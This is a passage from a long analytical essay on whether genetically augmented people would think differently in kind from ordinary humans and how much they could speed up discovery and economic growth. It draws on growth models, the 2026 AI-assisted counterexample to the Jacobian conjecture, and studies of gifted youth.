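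On this account, the biological change made people much better at learning from one another, and accumulated knowledge explains most of the remaining difference between us and chimpanzees. That fits the long delay before farming and writing, since people had brains of about the present size more than 100,000 years before either. If Henrich is right, augmented people would start from the same stock of knowledge as everyone else and add to it faster, in books and lessons that others could use, so the gap between them and us would not be like the one between us and chimpanzees. The AI researcher François Chollet likewise locates most human intelligence in civilisation rather than in the individual brain.

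Culture cannot be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees raised by people do not develop human abilities. In the late 1940s the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki as their child, and after years of training she could say about four words. Chimpanzees have poor control of their voices, so later researchers taught others to sign. Some learned more than a hundred signs, but few researchers think they learned grammar. Henrich also gives biology a role. He believes useful culture favoured genes for bigger brains, which could then hold more culture.

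The evidence about culture therefore weakens the argument from animals but doesn't refute it. A small biological difference can evidently determine whether a creature has access to culture at all. Some other limit in the human brain might restrict everything we do, as poor social learning restricts chimpanzees. But nobody has identified such a limit, and the chimpanzee case doesn't show whether one exists.

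It would help to know how large the differences in intelligence among people are compared with the gap between people and apes. Alexander reports that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky considers the distance between an average person and Einstein trivial compared with the distance between a mouse and a chimpanzee. But the researcher Katja Grace found that chess programs took about fifty years to progress from the level of the worst human players to that of the best, which suggests a wide human range. Alexander tentatively favors the wide range because the largest and smallest human brains in the sample differ by 450 cubic centimetres, while the smallest human brain is 550 cubic centimetres larger than the largest chimpanzee brain. He calls brain size a very weak proxy for intelligence.

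Neither answer gives much support to a difference in kind. If the human range is narrow, a gain of 30 or 50 points is a small step. If it is wide, people far apart on it still share a language, work together and teach one another, so a large gap alone does not prevent minds from understanding each other. However, some students never master calculus despite years of effort and good teaching, which is a problem for the universalists. Better methods or more time might help these students succeed. If not, ordinary people could likewise be unable to learn some of what an augmented teacher knows.

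### Whether there is a single scale to climb

The argument from animals assumes that minds can be ranked on a single scale, with chimpanzees below us and something else above. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject that assumption. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are countless goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them, so two equally reasonable formulas could give the same mind very different scores. A chess program defeats every human but cannot find its way to city hall, and humans cannot multiply long numbers at a glance or sense electric fields in water.

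The objection is to the idea that AI will progress from below human level to human level and then to superintelligence, but it also applies to Vinge's comparison. If intelligence doesn't fall on a single line, then "as far above us as we are above chimpanzees" has no definite meaning. A new mind might be brilliant at some things and helpless at others.

Even if the objection is right, a mind that did better than another at every task would be more intelligent however the tasks were weighted, and humans come close to this when compared with chimpanzees. A single scale also works better within our species than across species. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which is why psychologists can summarise the results in one score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that IQ may track a broader set of abilities in humans but deny that it does in other kinds of mind. Nobody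 has checked whether test results would still correlate in this way among people well above the present range. If raising the measurable part of ability distorted the rest, as Benson-Tilsen concedes it might, augmented people could be stranger than us without being superior overall.

### Finding and understanding: the Jacobian conjecture

An event in 2026 shows how much finding an idea differs from understanding it. It concerns the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomial maps that the mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939. A polynomial map in three dimensions turns three numbers into three others by adding and multiplying. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map is reversible within a small enough neighbourhood of any point. The conjecture was that if the determinant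 is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the whole map.

On 19 July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5. Write u for 1 + xy. The map turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, so if the conjecture were true, no two points would give the same result. But (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map cannot be reversed. A school pupil can check this. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), for example, the last formula gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0.

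Finding the map was harder. The mathematician Terence Tao explained why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. The determinant of a map of this size could contain about 1,300 terms that vary from point to point, and all of them have to cancel. A general map of the same size has only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 in each formula, so a blind search would almost certainly fail.

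Mathematicians quickly came to understand the counterexample. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the map by computer within a day. According to *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026), Andy Jiang posted a geometric explanation, also found using AI, one day after the announcement. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, reports that an infinite family of further examples followed on 20 July and another geometric explanation on 23 July. The paper also gives counterexamples in every dimension above two, but the two-dimensional case remains open.

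Tao's version of the explanation uses little more than factorising. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one produces a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, so it can come from three different linear-quadratic pairs, one for each choice of linear factor. But if the linear part shares no root with the quadratic, a slight change to the cubic moves the roots only slightly, and anyone who knows roughly which pair they started with can tell which factor to choose. The map is therefore reversible locally but not globally. The remaining step is to show that a suitable three-dimensional slice of these pairs is equivalent to ordinary space. Tao could prove this by calculation but had no fully satisfactory geometric reason for it.

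In September, van den Essen, who had worked on the problem since 1985, rebuilt the example by hand in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). He started from the fact that the last formula in Alpöge's map factorises as x(2 − 3xy − x²z), which cannot happen in any map that has a polynomial inverse. He looked for the simplest map with a similar factor, made the simplest choice at each later step, and ended with the equation 9λ² + 12λ + 4 = 0. Its only solution, λ = −2/3, gives essentially the same map as Alpöge's. Because van den Essen had seen the answer before he started, his route shows that someone who has the answer can understand it with elementary mathematics, not that the example was easy to find. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, explain which combinations of x, y and z appear in the formulas but leave the numbers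 in front of them as an open problem.

This episode supports the universalist view. Mathematicians failed to find the counterexample for 87 years, but once it was found, they largely understood it within a week. AI also helped explain it, which fits Hanson's expectation that people could learn from more capable minds. But the example fits on three lines, and its fame attracted many experts. A discovery that needed ten thousand pages, in a field with six specialists, would be a much harder test.

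Many mathematicians fear that such discoveries will arrive faster than anyone can absorb them. Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal declared in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026) that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight. Mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying it, until a student could learn it from a textbook. The signatories complain that AI companies often rush to announce solutions without isolating the new ideas or properly crediting earlier work. They argue that ideas conceived by AI would never become "fully alive" without mathematicians willing to develop them.

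Mathematicians differ in how they rank understanding and solving problems. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum from those who want understanding mainly in order to solve problems to those who solve problems mainly in order to understand. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), on the site Proofs and Prompts, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies that mathematicians have long relied on theorems they have not fully digested. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. In the same piece, M. Levent Doğan points out that universities rewarded the number of papers long before AI could write any.

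The declaration is evidence about pace. Its signatories say that understanding AI proofs takes time and willing people, but they do not claim that any proof is beyond human comprehension. If results kept coming faster than people could study them, mathematicians might be able to understand any one of them but never get to most of them. That would not be a difference in kind, but it supports Vinge's milder claim, and it would change mathematicians' daily work.

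### Augmented people with human brains

Much of what made Vinge's posthumans strange does not apply to people with improved genes. He imagined minds that could copy and merge pieces of themselves and communicate at widely varying speeds. Software might do these things, but brains in separate skulls cannot. The closest his essay comes to such a brain is a proposal to experiment on animal embryos, whose brains would grow around a dense electronic connection. Vinge thought this might eventually produce animals with extra senses and interesting intellectual abilities. A person who developed that way would no longer have an ordinary human brain plan, which would strengthen the argument for a difference in kind.

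Collective superintelligence is the most plausible of Bostrom's three forms for augmented people, since it needs only large numbers and good organisation. Speed superintelligence is out of reach, because neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second and no choice of existing gene variants will make them ten thousand times faster. The quality of people's thinking could improve, but how much depends on what genetic enhancement changes.

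Choosing the best genetic variants might mostly remove faults. Grace suggests that people differ in ability partly because each of us carries harmful mutations. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but adding a random part would not necessarily make it better. If much of the variation in IQ comes from such damage, selection would produce a human brain with unusually few faults. It could be remarkable, but its design would resemble ours.

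The genetic comparison with chimpanzees also suggests that such minds would not differ in kind from ours. The human and chimpanzee genomes differ at about 35 million single letters, apart from larger changes. A 30-point gain would take about 200 edits, each inserting a variant that many healthy people already carry. Most of the 35 million differences probably do nothing, so comparing the counts is not enough to answer the question. But the differences that made us human included new variants that spread to the whole species, whereas selection and most proposed editing would only recombine variants that people already have.

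Augmented people would also be familiar in Chilson and Schwitzgebel's sense, because their minds would work by the same mechanisms as ours. They would have a human childhood, learn a human language and need to explain themselves to parents, colleagues and voters. Von Neumann gives some idea of the result. He awed even Bethe, but undergraduates now learn his computer design.

The argument from animals therefore gives little reason to expect a difference in kind from gains of 30 or 50 IQ points. It is harder to judge whether people seven standard deviations above the mean would differ in kind, because almost none have existed, and Hsu's hypothetical person at 100 standard deviations is too far from any known brain to be evidence for either side. With the smaller gains, the more likely difficulty is the time ordinary people would need to learn what augmented people know. If an augmented student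 needed one year to master a subject and an ordinary student needed thirty, anyone could learn it in principle, but most people would still have to take it on trust.

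## Whether more brilliant people would speed up discovery and growth

Augmented people could transform the world by making ordinary discoveries much faster, even without a new kind of mind. In his 1998 comment on Vinge's essay, Hanson doubted that the extra speed would last. He argued that greater intelligence lowers the cost of certain kinds of work, and that a one-time fall in cost causes a one-time jump in world output, after which growth could be as slow as before.

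Economists call such a jump a level effect, and a lasting rise in the rate of growth a growth effect. A level effect is like a single large pay rise, while a growth effect is like getting larger rises every year. If two colleagues earn the same salary, and one gets 50 percent more at once and then 2 percent a year while the other gets 4 percent a year, the second catches up after about 21 years.

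Hanson expected a level effect because people do the easy things first. Schools teach the most useful ideas early, so extra years of schooling eventually add less. Computers made engineers far more capable over several decades, but chips kept improving at the same pace because each new design was harder than the last.

### A model of discovery

Economists have a standard way to express this idea, which Charles Jones of Stanford developed in the 1990s. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, reviews the model and its evidence. Apart from a constant and a change of letters, his central equation is:

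growth rate of A = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the stock of knowledge. Nobody can count ideas, so economists usually infer it from total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces with a given amount of labour and equipment.
- S is research effort, meaning the number of researchers adjusted for how effective each one is.
- λ (lambda) shows how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort produces improvements twice as fast. If it is lower, researchers partly duplicate one another's work.
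- β (beta) shows how quickly improvements get harder to find as knowledge grows. If β is 0, they never get harder. If β is 3, doubling the stock of knowledge makes the next 1 percent improvement eight times as much work.
- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the units.

The equation uses total effort, not effort per person, because any number of people can use an idea at once. A million workers need a million computers, but someone only has to invent the spreadsheet once.

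If β is above zero, constant effort produces slower and slower growth. Knowledge can grow steadily only if effort keeps growing, and knowledge's long-run growth rate is λ/β times that of effort. With λ = 1 and β = 3, effort must grow by 3 percent a year to keep knowledge growing by 1 percent. These figures are realistic. Jones reports that the number of researchers in the developed countries, China and Russia together grew by about 3 percent a year from 1991 to 2018, and that American productivity grew by an average of about 1 percent a year over the last half century.

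### Ten times the effort

If augmented researchers suddenly increase research effort tenfold, and that effort then keeps growing by 3 percent a year, growth in knowledge jumps from 1 percent a year to 10 percent. But faster discovery uses up the easier improvements sooner, and half of the extra growth is gone after about three years. In the long run, knowledge is about 2.2 times (10^(1/3)) what it would otherwise have been, and its growth returns to 1 percent a year.

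| Years after the jump in effort | Growth of knowledge per year | Knowledge relative to a world without the jump | Lead in years of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.0% | 1.5 | 40 |
| 25 | 1.7% | 1.8 | 58 |
| 50 | 1.3% | 2.0 | 69 |
| Long run | 1.0% | 2.2 | 77 |

The model therefore supports Hanson, but it shows that a level effect can be very large. The permanent lead would be 77 years, about the time from 1949 to 2026, and most of it would arrive within one generation.

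Level effects can also look like steady growth for a long time. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1950. Jones attributes only 0.3 points of this to population growth, the one lasting source of growth in his model. The rest came from changes that must eventually stop, including longer schooling (0.5 points) and a rising share of people in research (0.7 points).

A tenfold rise in effort is a demanding assumption. The world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers, according to figures Jones cites. Increasing their effort tenfold would require adding 90 million more like them, or 10 million augmented researchers who were each nine times as effective. If 10 million augmented children were born every year for twenty years, one in twenty would need to become researchers. But they would start work gradually, and if effort took 25 years to rise tenfold,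 growth would peak at about 3.6 percent a year instead of 10 percent, although the long-run gain would be the same.

Jones considers a more ordinary source of extra talent, the billions of people in China, India and elsewhere who have lacked the education or opportunity to become inventors. If economic development tripled the number of researchers, knowledge would end up 1.44 times as high. If it increased the number sevenfold, knowledge would end up 1.91 times as high. If half of that gain came within a century, annual growth would be 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points higher.

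Augmented researchers could matter more if populations shrink. Fertility in high-income countries as a group is already below replacement level. Jones shows that if the number of researchers falls forever, knowledge levels off at a fixed ceiling. If research effort shrank by 1 percent a year and knowledge were initially growing by 1 percent a year, the ceiling would be about 1.6 times today's level. Starting with ten times the effort would raise it to about 3.1 times today's level.

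### How fast ideas get harder to find

The value of 3 for β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which measures research effort as spending on research divided by the pay of skilled workers. By this measure, American research effort has grown more than twentyfold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has been flat or falling. If λ is 1, β is roughly the growth rate of effort divided by the growth rate of knowledge, and this ratio is about 3 for the whole economy.

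Bloom and colleagues also studied particular technologies. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, growing 35 percent a year. Keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so research effort grew by nearly 7 percent a year. Dividing 7 by 35 gives a β of 0.2. For corn and soybeans, β is around 6 or 7. How much brilliant researchers would speed up progress depends greatly on which figure applies.

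| β | Estimated for | Long-run gain from ten times the effort | Extra yearly growth if effort rises tenfold every 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Computer chips | 100,000 times | 46 points |
| 3 | Whole economy | 2.2 times | 3.1 points |
| 6 | Corn and soybeans | 1.5 times | 1.5 points |

Chips would hit physical limits long before they improved 100,000-fold. But an economy that depended mainly on technologies with a low β would gain far more from augmented researchers than the average suggests.

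The assumption that λ is 1 affects the initial jump in growth more than the long-run gain. If researchers duplicate much of one another's work and λ is 0.5, the same data imply a β of 1.5. The initial jump is then about threefold instead of tenfold, but it fades more slowly, and the long-run gain is still 2.2 times.

The estimate of β has more serious problems. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, warns that poor data and wrongly specified models can make such estimates highly uncertain or unreliable. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, object that Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from growth, so anything else that slows growth looks like a shortage of ideas.

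Fort and colleagues counted patents instead, for all American firms with employees from 1977 onwards. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose, and so did measures that give more weight to important patents. A 10 percent increase in a firm's research spending went with 2.6 percent more patents in the late 1970s and 4.8 percent more by the 2010s. Firms that added patents faster also raised their sales per worker faster, and this link did not weaken. The fall in growth came from the part that a firm's own patents do not explain.

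Patents are an imperfect measure, since many of the most valuable ideas in basic science are never patented. But if Fort and colleagues are right, augmented people would find more ideas than a β of 3 implies, while some other obstacle, perhaps regulation, weak competition, or firms learning less from one another, would limit the effect on growth. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, the think tank where Goldschlag works, argues that the economy needs more and more geniuses if Bloom and colleagues are right, but that geniuses may not be enough if they are wrong.

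Another possibility is that the average researcher has become less productive because research now recruits more widely. Fort and colleagues cite Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who show that research productivity falls for a time as less suitable people move into research from other jobs. If so, β is too high, and part of the problem is a shortage of exceptional ability, which augmented people would solve.

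In a rival family of models, augmented people would raise growth permanently. These models assume that improvements to any one product line never get harder, but that a growing population spreads its researchers over more and more lines. More effective researchers would raise the effort on every line, and so the growth rate. However, Bloom and colleagues found that improvements get harder within single firms and products too. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, an online essay comparing the approaches, tentatively attributes most of the long decline in progress per unit of research effort to this rising difficulty. The evidence that ideas get harder to find is good overall, but the figure of 3 could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

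### One brilliant generation after another

Enhancement could bring more than a single jump if each generation were more able than the last. If research effort rose tenfold with every 25-year generation, it would grow by an extra 9.2 percent a year. This would raise the annual growth rate of knowledge by a third as much, or about 3 percentage points.

World output now grows by roughly 3 percent a year, doubling about every 23 years. If output grew one for one with knowledge, an extra 3 percentage points of annual knowledge growth would cut the doubling time to about 12 years. Over a 75-year life, the world economy would grow about 80-fold instead of ninefold.

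Ever more brilliant generations would only double the rate of growth, a much smaller speed-up than farming or industry brought. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. Output doubled about every 230,000 years while people lived by hunting, and about every 900 years after they took up farming. Industry cut the doubling time to 15 years in one version of his model and 6.3 in another. In the second version, the industrial economy was still approaching the 6.3-year pace, and world output has not come near it since. Farming thus made growth about 250 times as fast, and industry made it at least 60 times as fast again.

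By this calculation, enhancement would fall far short of doubling world output every three years. With β at 3, that would require each generation to supply about three million times as much research effort as the one before.

Jones doubts that rising researcher quality could sustain even modest extra growth. If a year of education makes a researcher 5 percent more productive, then 20 years of it gives every generation of researchers the same advantage over untrained people. For quality to grow exponentially, a child whose parents knew twice as much would have to learn twice as much in every hour of school. He finds essentially no evidence for this.

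Like schooling, genetic enhancement would sustain growth only if each generation's gain multiplied research output by a similar factor. Nobody knows whether adding 30 IQ points per generation would do this, because nobody knows how output changes with IQ above the present range. The gains must also stop at whatever limit biology sets. If three generations each multiplied research effort by ten, they would increase it a thousandfold and raise knowledge tenfold over about 75 years. Growth would then fall back if the gains had reached the biological limit.

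Hanson allowed that growth might speed up again. Each earlier mode may have needed an economy of a certain size or a key technology to start. He calculated that a similar change within the next century could make the economy double about every two weeks, though the calculation rests on very few past transitions. He also suggested that the industrial mode might have begun because networks of specialists spread knowledge in a new way. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, close to the doubling time of output in one version of his model. On that account, people with much the same brains became more productive by organising themselves differently.

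### Problems that need the best minds

The model adds up researchers' ability, so ten ordinary researchers count the same as one who is ten times as effective. This is reasonable for cataloguing species or testing materials, but less so for a problem that only a very able person can solve, however many ordinary researchers work on it.

If such problems are what hold back progress, the gains could be much larger. Suppose, as an extreme case, that only people with IQs above 190 added to knowledge, and that β was still 3. Raising everyone's IQ by 30 points would multiply the number of such people by about 32,000 and lift the long-run level of knowledge about 32-fold. If everyone above 130 contributed equally, the same rise would lift the level only 2.8-fold.

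Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that biology depends heavily on exceptional researchers. He believes that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive most of its progress, and that more talented researchers could make them ten or more times as often. He points out that the same people often make several of these discoveries. Some also came long after they were possible. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses, since the 1980s, but took about 25 more years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

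Simultaneous discoveries, however, suggest that progress doesn't depend on individual geniuses. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, among them calculus and the theory of natural selection. If one discoverer had never lived, the world would have waited only a little longer. But Newton and Leibniz were both extraordinary, so their case shows only that calculus did not need one particular genius. It may still have needed someone of their ability, and a world with thousands of such people might have had calculus much earlier.

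Mathematicians failed to refute the Jacobian conjecture for 87 years, a recent example of a problem that was not solved just by having many people work on it. More searching of the same kind might have taken decades longer. It is hard to say how much of science is like this. An economy also needs vast numbers of small improvements that do not depend on rare ability, so the extreme case above is far too generous.

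### Enhanced people improving enhancement

Augmented people could work on enhancement, but more slowly than Vinge imagined, because their improvements would have to wait for children to grow up. If the first strongly enhanced children were born in 2045, they might begin serious research around 2070. Children born using methods they had developed by 2075 would begin around 2100, and a third generation around 2130.

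In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) expects parents' choice of genes to produce greater-than-human intelligence, which would then design its own successors. He accepts that the gains would build up slowly, over hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. He still calls this a momentous break in history, though not a singularity.

Pearce also describes a faster version, in which adults edit their own genes, become more able and use the new ability to edit them better. This would remove the wait for each generation. But the gains would soon run out if Benson-Tilsen is right that editing adult brains has a low ceiling. Pearce also admits that proper trials would take decades because humans live so long, and that ethics committees would probably refuse them, so he expects enthusiasts to experiment on themselves.

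People who edit their own genes would risk side effects like the one in Pearce's own example. Scientists gave mice extra copies of a gene involved in learning, and the mice learned better but also became more sensitive to pain. Pearce imagines a person correcting this with a second edit, but that edit could have side effects too, and without a comparison group, a self-experimenter could not easily tell whether an apparent gain was real.

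Some kinds of feedback would be quicker. Augmented researchers could find more reliable ways to make eggs from skin cells or lower the price of each birth, and parents could benefit the next year. Increasing the gain in ability would take longer, because researchers would have to wait at least until the children were old enough to test. Feedback is therefore likely to increase the number of augmented people faster than their ability.

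Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives several reasons to doubt that runaway self-improvement is possible. He is writing about AI, but some of his reasons apply no matter who is doing the research. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily caught fish go first. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Smarter researchers would discover more, but the remaining discoveries would still get harder to make.

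Thorstad also emphasises how much growth an intelligence explosion requires. In one of Bostrom's models, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Augmented people could not improve nearly this fast, because each generation would take years to grow up. Slower feedback over several generations remains possible. Thorstad's arguments are reasons to expect that feedback to weaken, but they don't prove that it must.

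One of his arguments is less convincing. He notes that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and other tasks. A 2018 blog post from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, makes the same point with a graph of chess ratings, which rose in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years. If designing better minds were like chess, the post argues, an intelligence explosion would produce growth barely faster than linear.

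Chess ratings use a scale on which every 400-point lead multiplies the odds of winning by 10, so a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. A program whose rating rises linearly therefore has exponentially improving odds against any fixed opponent. Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale, and intelligence has no natural scale that could settle the question.

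### What thinking cannot speed up

Better ideas do not help much if something else is in short supply. The philosopher Max More made this objection in the 1998 discussion. He pointed out that minds faster than ours would still have to do experiments, wait for the results, raise money and work with slower people and organisations. He thought that a few such minds would make little difference and that millions would bring impressively swift improvements, but he expected a surge rather than a sudden break.

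The slow steps in a process limit how much it gains from speeding up the others. Thorstad gives the example of a process in which nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before. The whole process can then run at most ten times as fast. In many fields, thinking takes up much less than nine-tenths of the time. In January 2020, Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December, so a perfect designer would have saved a few days out of eleven months.

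That example also shows that bottlenecks can change. The design took only days because researchers had spent decades learning how to deliver genetic instructions to cells. Better thinking during that time could have made the vaccine technology available for earlier epidemics. Able people can also choose more promising drugs to test, design trials that need fewer patients, and build faster measuring instruments.

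Amodei proposes that economists study the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much more a task yields when the people or machines doing it become smarter and everything else stays the same. He says these returns can be limited by slow experiments and living cells, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects these limits to be strong at first and, except for the laws of physics, to weaken as smarter people or machines find ways around them. For biology, he predicted that powerful AI would achieve in 5 to 10 years what human scientists would have done in 50 to 100.

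The simple model yields about 50 years' worth of progress in the ten years after a sudden tenfold rise in effort, which is close to the cautious end of that range. But the model assumes that laboratories, equipment and trial patients become available as fast as researchers do. If equipment matters as much as staff and only the staff becomes ten times as effective, total effort rises by a factor of only 3.2, and the long-run gain in knowledge is a factor of about 1.5 instead of 2.2.

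Regulation and public resistance could reduce the gain further. A new drug needs approval, a new power station needs a site, and a new way of teaching needs teachers willing to adopt it. Augmented people would also work in government and business, so they might improve these steps. But they would still have to persuade everyone else, and faster invention would give regulators more to assess.

### What AI shows about abundant thinking

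AI offers a partial test, because by 2026 it had made some kinds of thinking much easier to obtain. In mathematics, the Fields medallists who signed the declaration of September 2026 pointed out that understanding an AI's proof still takes time and willing people. When one stage of research gets easier, the bottleneck can move to a later one. In laboratory science that stage would often be testing, because a scientist with ten times as many hypotheses but no more equipment would leave more of them untested.

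If More's argument is right, untested ideas would accumulate, but progress could still be faster. A scientist with a hundred untested ideas can choose the best ten to test, which is better than having only ten ideas.

Organisations also take time to adapt to a new tool. In 1998, More noted that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. A similar delay could hide part of AI's effect for some years.

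Augmented people could do many of the tasks that might hold up AI-assisted work, such as running a laboratory, reviewing a colleague's code, judging a drug application or taking responsibility for a decision. Abundant human ability could therefore ease some of the bottlenecks that abundant AI would run into, but it would not make cells divide faster or shorten a ten-year study of ageing.

AI can multiply faster than augmented people. A company can copy a trained model as soon as it has the computers to run it, and can spend the earnings on more computers. Some economists forecast explosive growth on this basis, because AI researchers would become a kind of capital that the economy could accumulate without limit. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* replies that such forecasts depend on a narrow condition. Output grows towards infinity only if additional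 inputs bring increasing returns, and the growing difficulty of research may prevent that. Augmented people could not produce such growth even with increasing returns, because no amount of money can produce a trained adult in less than about twenty years.

AI and people may also be good at different parts of research. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain* (Mi, Xie and colleagues, 2025) models a division of labour in which AI condenses existing knowledge and human brains recombine it into new ideas. In this model, a modest improvement in AI can slow innovation because people learn less from one another's work. If brains alone could recombine ideas, augmented brains would be especially valuable. But an AI model found the Jacobian counterexample, which makes that assumption doubtful.

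The value of augmented researchers therefore depends partly on when they arrive. Ten million of them could bring something like the 77-year lead in the worked example if the world were still short of good ideas. But the first large generation would start work in the 2060s or later. If AI had made thinking plentiful in most fields by then, they would add far less to S, and their effect on growth would come mainly from work that AI still did badly or that other people didn't want to give it.

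## What past gains in ability did

How much augmented people would speed up research depends on how much more a very able person achieves than an able one, and on what happens when very able people become common. Nobody has tested this deliberately, but natural experiments provide partial evidence. A few children in every generation show rare ability, average intelligence test scores rose for most of the twentieth century, and political upheavals twice sent groups of outstanding scientists to the United States.

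### Whether an IQ of 170 beats 130

Chollet argues in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* that ability stops mattering somewhere around the level of a good scientist. He writes that there is no evidence that a person with an IQ of 170 is more likely to have a great impact on their field than a person with an IQ of 130 (reprinted in Mind Matters, 2018). The physicist Richard Feynman reported a score of 126, and James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, reported 124. Chollet notes that "legions of mediocre scientists" score the same. He estimates that roughly 50,000 living people have IQs of 170 or more, and asks how many of them will solve a problem even a tenth as significant as Watson's.

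Chollet thinks people's surroundings limit them before their brains do. A gifted person 10,000 years ago had no books, a small vocabulary and few hard problems to practise on, and he sees no sign that opportunities have since outgrown our mental potential. On this view, improving the brain alone is like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting more goods. If brains were the limit, he argues, the rare people with extreme IQs would already be solving problems that everyone had thought unsolvable.

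Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded. He begins with a retort from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson: "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" His main argument is that we can learn little about what is possible from differences among people, because human brains are nearly alike. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, too few for evolution to refine the ability, so any complicated mental machinery must be common to almost everyone. The failure of even the cleverest chimpanzees to build rockets doesn't show that people can't build them. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, surpassed all human players in three days.

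Yudkowsky also doubts that surroundings are the main limit. He imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but must still wait for their computers to run experiments. Progress might be only 50 times as fast, which would still be an enormous change.

This is a good answer about AI, but it gives less support to high hopes for augmented people. Their brains would be built like ours, and Yudkowsky's own argument implies that such brains differ only modestly from one another. The careers of very able people are therefore better evidence about augmented people than about machines.

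Chollet's examples are poor evidence, though, because people with moderately high IQs are so numerous. On a normal curve, about 650 million people alive today have IQs between 120 and 135, while only about 12,000 reach 170. Even if each of those 12,000 were ten thousand times as likely as someone in the larger group to make a discovery like Watson's, the larger group would make about five times as many such discoveries.

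The same problem affects a famous story about the psychologist Lewis Terman. In the 1920s he selected about 1,500 Californian children with very high IQs and followed them through life. None won a Nobel Prize, but two boys he had tested and rejected, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, did. Terman had rejected a great many children, and Nobel Prizes are so rare that 1,500 people would probably win none even if each had a hundred times the usual chance.

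### The precocious youth study

A fair test has to compare the success rates of people at different levels of ability. The psychologist Julian Stanley made this possible in 1971 by starting the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth. By 2016, the study had followed some 5,000 people for up to 45 years (Nature, 2016).

Stanley's method was to give children a test meant for much older students. Exams for adults often have too low a ceiling to separate the able from the exceptional. Benbow and Lubinski (2009), in *Extending Sandra Scarr's Ideas About Development to the Longitudinal Study*, note that 30 percent of test-takers on the mathematical part of the main American graduate admissions exam in the early 2000s scored 700 or more out of 800. Twelve-year-olds who take the SAT, a college entrance exam for 17-year-olds, score across its whole range. That spread matters because the top 1 percent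 of people have IQs from about 137 to over 200, more than a third of the full range.

*Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences* (Park, 2007) examined 2,409 people who had scored in the top 1 percent before they turned 13. About four in five answered a survey at around age 33, and Park later searched university websites and databases for their professorships, patents and books. At least 25 years after the test, they had 817 patents and 93 books between them, and one of them, Terence Tao, had won the Fields Medal.

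Differences within this group bear most directly on Chollet's claim. Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, divided more than 2,300 participants into quarters by SAT score. The top quarter did much better than the bottom quarter at earning doctorates, publishing, obtaining patents and reaching the top 5 percent of incomes. Similarly, Park found that among the 18 participants who won science or mathematics posts at America's 50 leading universities, the lowest mathematics score was 580, which was higher than the scores of more than 60 percent of the whole sample.

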